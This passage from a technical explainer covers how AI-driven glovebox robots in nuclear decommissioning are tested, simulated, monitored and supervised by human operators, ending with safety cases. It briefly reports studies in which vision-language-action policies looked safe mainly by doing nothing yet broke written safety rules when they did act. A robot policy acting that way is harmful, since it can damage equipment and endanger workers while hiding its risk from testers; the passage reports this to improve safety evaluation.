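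Cutting the power to a glovebox or hot-cell robot can leave it in a dangerous position, such as with a transfer port half open or a container raised, so the robot needs a way to retreat safely. The arm might have to lower its load, release it, withdraw through the port and let the door close. An operator's command or a second fault could occur at any point. A person can easily overlook one of the resulting sequences, but a model checker can examine them all and confirm that the door never closes on the arm. Engineers would still have to test whether the switch on the port correctly detects that the arm is clear.

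## Testing and what it can prove

The proofs in the last section left out the camera, the gripper and the objects in the glovebox, so engineers also have to run the robot and count how often it fails. Even if it never fails in testing, its failure rate is still unknown, and the number of trials limits how low engineers can claim it is.

### What a clean record shows

If a robot fails each task independently with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5 per cent for some value of *p*, a clean record would be surprising, so engineers can reject that value with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline is where

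(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

Showing that a robot fails at fewer than 1 per cent of its tasks takes about 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 475 trials. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, which is within the target, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

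| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Testing time at five minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | about 4 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

For a robot that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a testing time of about 3/λ, where λ is the failure rate per hour. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that a robot fails less often than that would take about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years. A hundred identical robots could complete the test in about three and a half years if nobody changed their software.

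*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) was one of two papers that year that made the difficulty of proving very high reliability by testing well known. Its example is a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

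Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as an observer's degree of belief. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. They argue that better mathematics cannot solve the problem because there is too little evidence. They also report that British nuclear guidelines of the time ruled out any claim that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, by the formula above.

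### Assumptions that robot tests break

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that the failure probability stays constant, that test conditions match those in use, and that the testers notice every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for a robot in a glovebox.

Each job in a glovebox starts with whatever the previous job left behind, so one displaced pipe can spoil several jobs in a row. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks in which nobody resets the scene between jobs, recommends either counting a whole run as one observation or accounting for the dependence between its jobs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that sharing a set-up or operator can also make trials dependent.

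Repeating trials with the same few objects causes a similar problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the testers used, not how many trials they ran. For example, a robot might handle ten pipes 30 times each without a failure, giving 300 clean trials. If a pipe's shape entirely determines whether the robot can handle it, the test contains only ten independent observations. The upper limit on the share of pipes that the robot can't handle is then 26 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent observations would give.

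The failure rate may also change as gripper pads wear or dust settles on the window. Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate requires even more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for different points in the mission.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Engineers can't put together a representative set of test cases for a glovebox whose contents haven't been catalogued. Records from gloveboxes that crews have already emptied would help, but the next one may contain something different.

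Testers also need to count hazardous movements, not only hours, because a robot can appear safe by doing very little. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, tested vision-language-action models on simulated household tasks with written safety rules. Without extra training, the models appeared safe in 78 to 83 per cent of runs, largely because they often did nothing. In the runs where they touched a task object, they broke a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time. A glovebox arm could similarly build up thousands of hours without an incident while hardly moving.

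### How researchers test robot policies

Published robot experiments often have too few trials to support a strong safety claim. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) bases each success rate on ten trials and lists the 95 per cent confidence interval for every possible score. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from 72 to 100 per cent, and eight out of ten with a rate from 49 to 94 per cent.

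*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 real trials to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points. Comparing two policies takes more trials. According to *Physical AI*, engineers need about 356 independent trials of each policy for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one.

One of the most careful evaluations so far is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team. Large behaviour models are policies trained on demonstrations of many different tasks. The team tested whether this broad training helps when they then train the policy further on a single task. For each combination of task, policy and test condition, they ran 50 real trials and usually 200 in simulation.

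The real trials were blind, so the person running the robot did not know which policy was in control. For each starting arrangement, the team tested every policy in random order before moving to the next, so that gradual changes, such as in the lighting, would not favour one policy. To restore an arrangement, the operator matched the live camera view to a picture overlaid on the screen.

With this much data, the team found that broad training improved results overall and cut the task-specific data needed by a factor of three to five. Many of the effects were too small to detect with the usual number of trials, and the team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. *Physical AI* cites an audit of results on the LIBERO tasks, which also found that many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

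Even a large trial can be poorly reported. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the published results of RoboArena, a double-blind comparison across seven institutions with thousands of runs, include neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy.

Researchers can run fewer trials by using a sequential test, in which they check the evidence after each trial and stop once it is strong enough. *Physical AI* cites one such test that reduced the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores, which contain more information than a pass or fail. The statistics have to account for the stopping rule from the start, because someone who stops an ordinary test when the score looks good will overestimate the robot's performance.

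These methods mostly show which policy is better, whereas a nuclear operator needs to know how often one policy fails. The TRI team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50 per cent, because that makes differences between policies easiest to see. It also had separate reviewers check about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 real runs. In 2.3 per cent of cases, they disagreed with the original scoring on whether the robot had succeeded. That level of disagreement hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, but it would make a claimed failure rate of 1 per cent meaningless.

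A test can also count a run as successful even though the robot acted unsafely. In Peng and colleagues' tests, robots broke a safety rule in 6 to 21 per cent of successful runs, and two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke one.

### What simulation adds

Butler and Finelli observed that testing much faster than real time can make it feasible to demonstrate very low failure rates for some slow systems. Simulation allows robots to be tested this way. A thousand simulated arms, each running at ten times real speed, would accumulate 3 million hours in less than two weeks. Simulated arms can also push pipes through gloves without hurting anyone, and engineers can repeat a starting arrangement exactly. Because the simulator records the true position of every object, a program can check safety rules at each step, as Peng and colleagues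 did in more than 23,000 runs.

But the bound from simulation applies to the real robot only if the simulation reproduces the causes of real failures, and there are several reasons why it may not.

Simulators calculate motion in short steps from each object's mass, shape and friction. Small errors in these values can change whether a simulated pipe slips out of the gripper. Contact is particularly difficult to simulate because real surfaces deform where they touch, while many simulators treat objects as rigid, let them overlap slightly and then push them apart. A loose rubber glove is even harder because it can fold, stretch and stick to itself. Simulated camera images may also lack the scratches, reflections and radiation noise of a real glovebox.

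*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) addresses some of these problems for soft toys and rope. Simulated success rose and fell with real success as training continued, but the two rates sometimes differed. The paper attributes this to remaining differences in appearance and motion, and to the small number of test runs.

Simulated and real tests can also differ in their rules. In the TRI study, policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run after a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end a real one. When the team applied the same time limit to the real runs, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

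Imrie and Stefanakos trained the York glovebox arm in simulation, so they want separate assurance evidence for the simulator, including how accurate its physics is and how closely it matches the real working conditions.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers measure agreement by testing the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when they have no linear relationship. *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences across all policies. It is zero if the simulator puts every policy in the right order. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*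 (2025), which tests surgical robot policies, adds the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success.

A simulator can score perfectly on correlation and ranking and still dangerously overestimate how often policies succeed. For example, three policies might succeed in 50, 65 and 80 per cent of real trials but in 69, 84 and 99 per cent of simulated ones. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect, but the best policy fails one real task in five, compared with one simulated task in a hundred. The overestimate shows up only in the mean bias error, which is 19 percentage points.

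In recent studies, simulated and real results agree well on task success, with some large exceptions. *DREAM* (2026) and *WorldComposer* (2026) build simulations from real scenes and compare several policies. *X2Real* (2026) copies a real test booth and reports how well one policy's simulated scores match its real ones across tasks.

| Study | Correlation with real results | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
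| *DREAM* | 0.98 and 0.99 for success on two tasks | Simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| *WorldComposer* | 0.91 for success | The ranking of policies was consistent |
| *X2Real* | 0.96 for success on general manipulation, 0.74 on all tasks | On one task, success was 70% in reality and 0% in simulation |

Some of the high correlations are based on very few data points. *DREAM* compares three policies on each task, and three unrelated pairs of scores would give a correlation of 0.98 or higher roughly one time in sixteen. The direction of the error also varies, so an engineer can't apply a standard correction. In *DREAM*, success was usually lower in simulation than in reality, but *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which uses a learned simulator, found slightly higher scores in simulation.

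The correlations in the table concern task success, but an operator also needs to know whether a simulation predicts harm. Peng and colleagues also applied their safety rules to a physical arm, in scenes that only approximately matched the simulated ones. They found partial agreement between the simulated and physical results, and concluded that simulation can give useful but imperfect indications of real safety problems. Spills, tipping and collisions depend on details of contact that simulators reproduce poorly, so closer copies of the real scenes might improve the agreement. Until someone measures this agreement for a glovebox, a low rate of torn gloves in simulation is weak evidence about how often real gloves would tear.

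Engineers can combine real and simulated tests. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is about how a few real trials and many simulated ones can together give a valid confidence interval. The general idea is to run some starting arrangements both ways, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the simulated score. If a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of simulated runs, but its success rate on the paired arrangements is 6 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 84 per cent. This works well for common failures. When failures are rare, the paired trials may contain no real ones, so engineers can't use them to tell how many failures the simulator has missed.

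### Searching for failures

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare faults, so engineers also look for them deliberately. In an adversarial search, an algorithm changes the simulated scene to make the robot do worse. It might move the lamp, turn the pipe and shift the glove, keep whichever changes bring the pipe closest to the glove, and repeat. In fault injection, engineers introduce a fault, such as a frozen camera image or a delayed command, and check whether the robot reaches a safe state. The space-debris team in the last section used fault injection to test its monitors.

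Engineers can also make the task harder until the robot fails, for example by giving it longer and longer pipes. When an audience member asked Imrie about such "destructive testing", he called it invaluable because the data help engineers show that they understand how the system behaves. If the arm can handle pipes up to 45 centimetres long but starts to hit the glovebox frame with longer ones, engineers know what limit to set and what to monitor.

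None of these methods gives a failure rate. The overall rate is

P(failure) = Σ P(s) · P(failure | s)

where *s* is a type of situation, P(*s*) is how often it occurs in use, and P(failure | *s*) is how often the robot fails in it. A search finds situations in which the last term is high but does not show how often they occur. If the arm drops 40 per cent of pipes when glare covers them, and glare affects one job in 1,000, this fault adds 0.04 percentage points to the failure rate. If glare affects one job in ten, it adds 4 points. With reliable figures for P(*s*), engineers could weight the results of a search and estimate the overall rate, but for old waste such figures rarely exist.

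A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The robot may be robust, or the algorithm may never have varied the condition that matters. Mechanical engineers can often argue that a beam that survives twice the expected load will survive the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no comparable measure of stress, so they regard stress testing as an aid to debugging rather than a way to measure reliability. A search is still worth running before the 300 clean trials, because a fault it finds in an afternoon could otherwise appear at trial 290.

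### Why retraining can void earlier results

The statistical bound applies only to the version that engineers tested. If they then correct a fault, they have to show that the correction did not introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad correction can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a correction seems to be a long period of running without failure.

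Returns also diminish as testing continues, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures reached by then. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average reached by that point.

These arguments concern ordinary programs. Retraining a neural network has wider side effects, which can be severe. When the TRI team gave a broadly trained model further training on turning a cup upside down, the model became substantially worse at that task, succeeding in only 33.5 per cent of simulated trials. In 89 of 200 trials, the arm never left its starting position. In the soft-object simulation study, one policy's success at packing a toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen significantly by 7,000, both in simulation and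 on the real robot.

Even cleaning the training data can have side effects. Some of the TRI demonstrations began with a pause before the arm moved. Removing these pauses improved single-task policies in simulation but made the broadly trained model more likely to start a task nobody had asked for.

Repeating the same training can also produce a different policy, because training involves random choices. The TRI team notes that its confidence intervals describe only the networks it tested and do not account for this variation. The team also discovered a data-processing error after finishing the evaluation. Repeating all the real trials would have cost too much, so it checked the corrected version in a smaller simulated experiment, which showed little difference under normal conditions. That was reasonable for research, but a nuclear operator in the same position would have a corrected robot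 with no results from real trials.

### Carrying evidence over

Retesting from the beginning after each update might take longer than the work itself, so engineers have looked for ways to reuse earlier evidence. One is staged deployment, in which the robot starts where failures do little harm and moves to more hazardous work as its record grows. Auto-SAS will do this by sorting non-radioactive material before real waste. Early stages expose faults at low risk, but a clean record with mock waste does not show that the robot will handle real waste safely. Engineers also have to restart the record if they retrain the policy between stages.

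Littlewood and Strigini discuss a related approach, in which engineers make one small improvement at a time and leave each in use long enough to build a convincing record. This works when engineers understand how each part affects the whole, so it suits a new gripper pad better than a new set of neural network weights.

Conservative Bayesian inference tries to reuse evidence by calculation. Engineers state only a belief they can defend, such as a probability θ that the new version's failure rate is no more than a low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable case compatible with that belief. If the rate is within ε, it is exactly ε, and otherwise it is just above the limit *p* that the engineers want to show. After *n* clean trials, their confidence that the rate is no more than *p* is at least

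θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Engineers might base θ on previous updates. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no prior opinion who has seen a development method succeed all *n* times should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successful updates, θ would be 6/7, or about 86 per cent. With ε = 0.1 per cent and *p* = 1 per cent, the next version would then need 128 clean trials for 95 per cent confidence. If θ were only 50 per cent, it would need 326, so a weak prior belief does not reduce testing below the ordinary 300 trials.

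The saving is smaller than it looks. To count the five earlier updates as successes, engineers have to know that each had a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each version. The calculation also assumes that the sixth update resembles the other five, although engineers may have made it because the robot met something new. For a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, with ε ten times lower, the same 86 per cent belief cuts the testing time from 342 years to about 146. The method is useful because it shows how much of a claim rests on prior belief, but it can't replace missing evidence.

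Evidence about parts that have not changed carries over more easily. If a conventional monitor guards the boundary in front of a glove, retraining the policy does not change the monitor's program. Engineers then need to find out how often the new policy triggers the monitor, which happens often enough to measure. If it does so in 15 of 300 trials, the true share is probably between 3 and 8 per cent. A monitor that fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 would then let the pipe past the boundary in at most about one job in 125,000. Showing this by testing the whole robot would take about 375,000 jobs in which the pipe never passed the boundary.

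As with the inspection robot's supervisor, the calculation assumes the two failures are independent and covers only harms the monitor can detect. The monitor also needs its own 30,000 clean demands, but engineers can generate many of these quickly by feeding it simulated joint positions. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend designing the plant so that its safety never depends on complex software being extremely reliable.

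## The human operator as a safeguard

Many designs for AI-driven robots depend on a person to catch what the monitors and filters miss, or to take over when a monitor raises an alarm. The operator can prevent harm only if they notice the problem in time and have a control that overrides the robot.

### From hand control to supervision

The operator steers the arm in direct teleoperation and shared control, whereas in supervised autonomy the software chooses the movements while a person watches and can intervene.

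Adelard distinguishes three levels of human oversight. With a human in command, the AI performs only the task specified, and only on request. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all of the AI's decisions or the most important ones. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person supervises. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear work. It suggests a human in command for more critical uses, or while a site introduces a new system.

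| Arrangement | Who chooses the movement | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | The operator | Any movement, usually by letting go of the controller |
| Shared control | The operator and the software together | The whole arm, with a stop button, but not always the software's share of a movement |
| Autonomy with approval (human in the loop) | The software, once the operator approves the plan | A bad plan before it starts, then the arm while it moves |
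| Supervised autonomy (human on the loop) | The software | The arm, once the operator notices a problem |

In all four arrangements, a protective stop or a monitor can also halt the arm without waiting for the operator.

The operator approves a plan, such as "short piece, left-hand container", rather than each command. A policy that outputs 20 commands a second produces 3,600 in a three-minute job, which is too many for anyone to check one by one. Approving the plan can prevent the robot from choosing the wrong object, but the arm can still drag the right object across a glove.

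### How shared control guesses and blends

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into three parts: estimating what the operator intends, planning a movement to achieve it, and blending that movement with the operator's own command.

The software estimates the operator's intent from each movement of the hand controller. Suppose two pieces of pipe lie in a glovebox, and the software initially gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the target. The operator then makes a movement that is four times as likely if they want the left piece as if they want the right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the left piece rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. A second movement of the same kind raises it to 16/17, about 94 per cent. But an operator who wants the right piece may have to move left first to get round a clamp, and the software would then assign a high probability to the wrong piece.

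The simplest way to blend the two commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − β)u_human + βu_robot

Here u_human is the velocity the operator commands, u_robot is the velocity the software plans, and β is the software's share of control, from 0 (direct teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). In many systems β grows with the software's confidence about the target, so the operator gets the most help when the software is most likely to be right. *Robot Trajectron V2* reports that blending based on confidence generally performs better because it accounts for uncertainty about the operator's intent. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), choosing β is still the hard part because the right value depends on the task, the operator's skill and preferences, and the uncertainty of the robot's policy.

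A confident wrong guess can turn the arm against its operator. Suppose the operator moves towards the right-hand piece at 0.10 metres per second, while the software assists at 0.10 metres per second towards the left-hand piece, in exactly the opposite direction. If β is 0.7, the velocity towards the operator's target is

u = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × (−0.10) = −0.04 m/s

The arm therefore moves towards the wrong piece at 4 centimetres per second while the operator pushes the other way. To stop it by steering, the operator would have to command about 0.23 metres per second, which the controller may not allow. The stop button still works, but it stops the whole arm. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) notes that operators often lose control in this way when the software's confidence is high. It adds that confidence estimates are noisy, so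 engineers struggle to find a setting that is neither too timid nor too aggressive.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) also points out that blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If a post stands in front of the gripper, the operator might steer left around it while the software plans a path to the right. With β at 0.5 and equal sideways speeds, the sideways movements cancel and the arm drives straight into the post. A safety filter should therefore check the blended command, not the two commands that went into it.

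### Keeping the operator in charge

One remedy is to cap β. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) sets the limit at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control. In the example above, a β of 0.8 would still move the arm towards the wrong piece at 6 centimetres per second. When the two commands are equal and opposite, the arm moves in the operator's direction only if β is below 0.5. A cap of 0.4 would move the arm towards the operator's target at 2 centimetres per second, but it would reduce the help the operator gets when the software is right.

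Another remedy is to lower β when the operator seems to disagree. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) gives the person more authority when none of the software's candidate goals explains their movements. This would help an operator who wants to push a loose cable aside when those goals involve only pipes and containers. *BlenDAgger* (2026) shifts control towards the person when the two commands point in different directions, when the policy is uncertain, or when the person's input is large. It sets separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so an operator could correct the gripper's height and still have help with its angle. It also changes the weights gradually to give the operator time to adjust, although a wrong movement would presumably continue for a moment.

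The software can also highlight its guess on the screen and wait for the operator to confirm it by pressing a button. At two seconds per grasp, confirming 200 grasps a day would take less than seven minutes. However, an operator who has confirmed hundreds of correct guesses may press the button out of habit, without looking.

Force cues make the extra button unnecessary. The hand controller can push gently towards the software's target, so that the operator feels a disagreement before the arm has moved far. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses a simpler touch cue in a two-armed system. The handle signals that the robot is intervening, and control returns to the operator when the assistance ends. In *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025), 20 volunteers used a robot arm to erase crosses from a whiteboard, with and without force feedback. Those who preferred the feedback said it helped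 them confirm that their actions matched their intentions.

Engineers can also avoid blending by giving control to either the person or the software at any one time. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared this with shared control for driving a telepresence robot, with a one-second delay, past toxic pools, and found similar outcomes. Steering a mobile robot is much simpler than handling pipes, so this is weak evidence about gloveboxes. If blending brings no clear benefit there either, switching would be the safer choice because the operator always knows who is in control.

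### How far the arm travels before a person can stop it

Suppose a learned policy is moving a pipe at 0.25 metres per second when it heads for a glove. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice and press the stop button, and the communication link adds 0.3 seconds in total for the picture to arrive and the command to return. Before the command reaches the arm, the pipe travels

0.25 × (1.5 + 0.3) = 0.45 m

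Braking adds about 4 centimetres, using the earlier figures for the glovebox monitor. That monitor needed a gap of about 6 centimetres at the same speed, so a human operator needs roughly eight times as much room.

A faster link makes little difference because most of the delay is human. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) connected operators in Bristol to an arm in Genoa with a round-trip delay below 0.1 seconds. With that link, the pipe in the example would still travel about 40 centimetres. In their system, the operator moved the tool along the surface while a controller beside the arm made the fastest corrections, regulating how hard the tool pressed, so the link delay did not affect the contact force.

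Slowing the arm helps more. If a glove is 10 centimetres away, the operator can prevent contact when the arm moves at about 5 centimetres per second, but at that speed the arm takes 20 seconds to cross a metre instead of four. This assumes that the operator is watching the right screen and recognises the problem at once. If they look away for three seconds, the arm moves another 15 centimetres and hits the glove. No operator can realistically react quickly enough to catch a dropped object.

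### Seeing the problem and taking over

Operators behind a wall see only what the cameras show them. A flat picture makes distance hard to judge, and the arm or its load can hide the object the operator needs to see. More cameras help, but someone has to watch them. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors*, Ramos, Sagar and colleagues (2026) studied teleoperated cutting and noted that several views can be very beneficial but may also make it harder to keep control of the tool.

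An operator who watches the same camera feed as the robot's control policy is a less independent check than they seem. Glare that hides the end of a pipe hides it from both. Giving the operator a separate camera at a different angle reduces this shared weakness.

An operator who notices a problem still has to take over safely. The operator needs to know whether the gripper is holding something and what the robot was trying to do. The hand controller may also be in a different position from the arm, which could make the arm jump when it starts to follow the operator. García Cárdenas and colleagues prevented this on their touchscreen by ignoring the operator's finger whenever it was too far from the tool's current position.

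### What user studies have measured

In the Bristol experiment, 20 people used the arm for a task modelled on swabbing a surface for contamination. They had to follow a wavy path and fill a rectangle with each of three control methods, in random order. The methods were a games joystick, a touchscreen that the tool followed directly, and a single click that made the robot play back the whole movement. After using each method, the participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100.

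| | Joystick | Touchscreen | One click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 5.38 min | 2.50 min | Not compared |
| Share of wavy path covered | 84.1% | 90.7% | Not compared |
| Area wiped outside the rectangle, relative to the target area | 17.3% | 4.2% | Not compared |
| Mean workload | 52 | 43 | 31 |

A better interface thus improved speed and accuracy while the operator kept steering, which is useful for sites that may not need a learned policy. One-click playback required the least effort, but García Cárdenas and colleagues included it only as a benchmark for low workload, because it works only when the task is fixed and fully known. They also note that the participants were not professional operators and had little time to practise.

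The comparison does not show how well people supervise an autonomous robot, because nobody had to rescue a failing one. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) comes closer. It gave 16 people a monitoring task to do while they placed objects with a robot arm. Compared with a joystick, supervisory control reduced their mean workload from 32.5 to 18.3 and shortened the placement task, but they were neither faster nor more accurate at monitoring. The sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that reducing operators' workload makes them more watchful.

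Pérez-D'Arpino and Khurshid, in *Experimental assessment of human-robot teaming for multi-step remote manipulation with expert operators*, tested people with more relevant experience. In their system, software helped the operator plan movements. This assistance made the work faster within the same interface and removed a significant effect of operator expertise. The result is a strong argument for assistance at a site short of skilled staff, but it does not show how a less skilled operator would cope if the assistance failed.

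Automation does not always save time. *Re-expression of manual expertise through semi-automatic control of a teleoperated system* found that people took significantly longer to handle vials by semi-automatic remote control than by hand. It concludes that operators need to be able to adjust the vial's movement more quickly.

None of these experiments measured how often trained nuclear operators stop an AI-driven robot before it does harm. A site would need that figure to count the operator as a safeguard.

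### Lost practice and misplaced trust

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than normal running, but the person gets less practice because the machine does the normal work. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual control, which their successors will not have.

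*Towards advanced robotic manipulation for nuclear decommissioning*, an early pilot study, describes an ageing workforce of highly skilled experts who do most of the nuclear remote handling work with mechanical manipulators of 1960s design. These experts would probably supervise an AI-driven robot well, but people who have only ever watched such a robot work might not.

Operators get less practice at taking over as the robot improves. An operator who supervises 50 tasks a day would take over about every two days if the robot failed at one task in 100. If it failed at one in 10,000, the operator would take over once every 200 working days, or about once a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

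Adelard expects operators to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. A site could schedule regular manual sessions on mock waste or in a simulator. These sessions take up working time, and the skill takes a long time to build. Qualifying as a remote handling operator at the Joint European Torus can take up to two years.

Operators also have to judge when to trust the robot. Adelard describes several reasons operators rely on an AI system too much. They may have seen it succeed on easy cases and expect the same on hard ones, remember how well it performed before a sensor degraded, or doubt their own ability to do a complex task. They rely on it too little when it makes early mistakes on tasks that look simple, or gives so many false alarms, as in the earlier failure-detector example, that they ignore the real ones.

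Adelard considers current methods unable to explain correctly why a network produced its answer, so an explanation from the system may not help the operator. A clearer display may help more. If the screen marks "low-level waste" as the network's prediction and shows the measured radiation beside it, the operator can compare the two without having to understand the network.

### From noticing a problem to correcting it

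Adelard breaks human intervention into eight activities. Suppose a network has labelled a piece of intermediate-level pipe as low-level waste. As the arm lifts the pipe, an operator sees an unexpectedly high radiation reading and suspects a problem (problem detection). They tell the shift supervisor (problem indication), and together they establish that the label is wrong (error detection). They report this to the engineers (error indication), who study the logs and images (error investigation) and trace the mistake to a reflection on the pipe (error explanation). Someone also has to keep the arm from releasing the pipe (error control), and the engineers later change the system to prevent a repeat (error correction).

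Adelard lists control after explanation and investigation, but when a robot arm is moving, control has to come first. The operator therefore needs the authority to stop the robot on suspicion alone. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system even if the investigation then finds no error, but they are unlikely to do so if managers treat each unnecessary stop as a failure.

The later activities depend on equipment that engineers have to build in advance. Adelard recommends logs that let the operator trace a decision, and controls for changing a setting or returning to an earlier, trusted state.

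Detecting problems is the operator's least dependable activity. Some errors have no visible symptom, as when the network gives a plausible but wrong label to a pipe that nobody measures. Operators may also mistake correct behaviour for a failure, because an AI system may reach its goal by an unusual route. For example, if the arm moves away from the container to avoid a hanging cable, an operator who stops it may leave it in a worse position.

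### A safeguard or someone to blame

Adelard warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", a person who is held responsible for failures they may be unable to recognise or explain. For example, a site's procedure might rely on the operator to stop a robot arm in an emergency. If the arm is moving at 0.25 metres per second and is 10 centimetres from a glove, it will reach the glove in 0.4 seconds, before the operator can stop it. An investigation could still record the torn glove as operator error.

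The case for keeping a person involved is that rules and training data cover only what somebody anticipated. An operator may see a bulging container, realise that gas has built up inside, and call a chemist before the robot touches it, even if no monitor checks for bulges. When the brake on the Fukushima arm would not release, people had to work out what had failed and decide what to do next.

The warning holds for hazards that develop in a second or two, which a monitor or a physical barrier has to guard against. Human judgement is most valuable when the robot can wait safely while somebody thinks. Engineers can provide that time by making the robot pause before each step that is hard to undo, such as cutting a pipe or releasing it into a container. Four pauses of ten seconds would lengthen a five-minute job by about 13 per cent.

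A site can also test whether its operators catch failures. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) sets out a method in which people supervise a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. Everyone sees the same recorded run, which includes planned failures, so the researchers can compare how soon each person intervenes. A nuclear site could do the same with a glovebox mock-up. If trained operators stopped 45 of 50 planned failures in time, their true success rate would probably be between 78 and 97 per cent.

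Operators who know they are being tested will watch more closely than usual, so the result may be too optimistic. A more realistic test would hide the failures among ordinary tasks on mock waste. If one task in 1,000 failed, ten operators each doing 50 tasks a day would need 100 working days to provide 50 observations.

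## Building a safety case that a regulator can accept

Operator tests, formal proofs and counts of clean trials each cover one part of a robot. Before the robot handles radioactive material, British nuclear operators combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The operator is responsible for the safety case, and ONR can examine it before the work goes ahead.

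### From claim to evidence

A nuclear safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the arm will not tear a glove while carrying a pipe". Evidence includes test results, calculations and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 300 trials without a failure using plastic pellets are evidence, but they support a claim about corroded pipe only if engineers can argue that pellets and pipe are alike in the ways that matter.

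Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can attach evidence to each. The glove claim might depend on these four.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor knows where the end of the pipe is | Calibration of the joint sensors; measured length of each pipe |
| The monitor blocks any command that would carry the pipe past the boundary | Proof of the monitor's program |
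| The arm stops within the distance the monitor assumes | Braking tests with the heaviest load |
| The glove stays behind the boundary | None yet |

Because the gloves hang loose, the last claim needs separate evidence, which more braking tests would not provide. A reviewer can see this gap immediately in the table but could easily miss it in several hundred pages of test reports.

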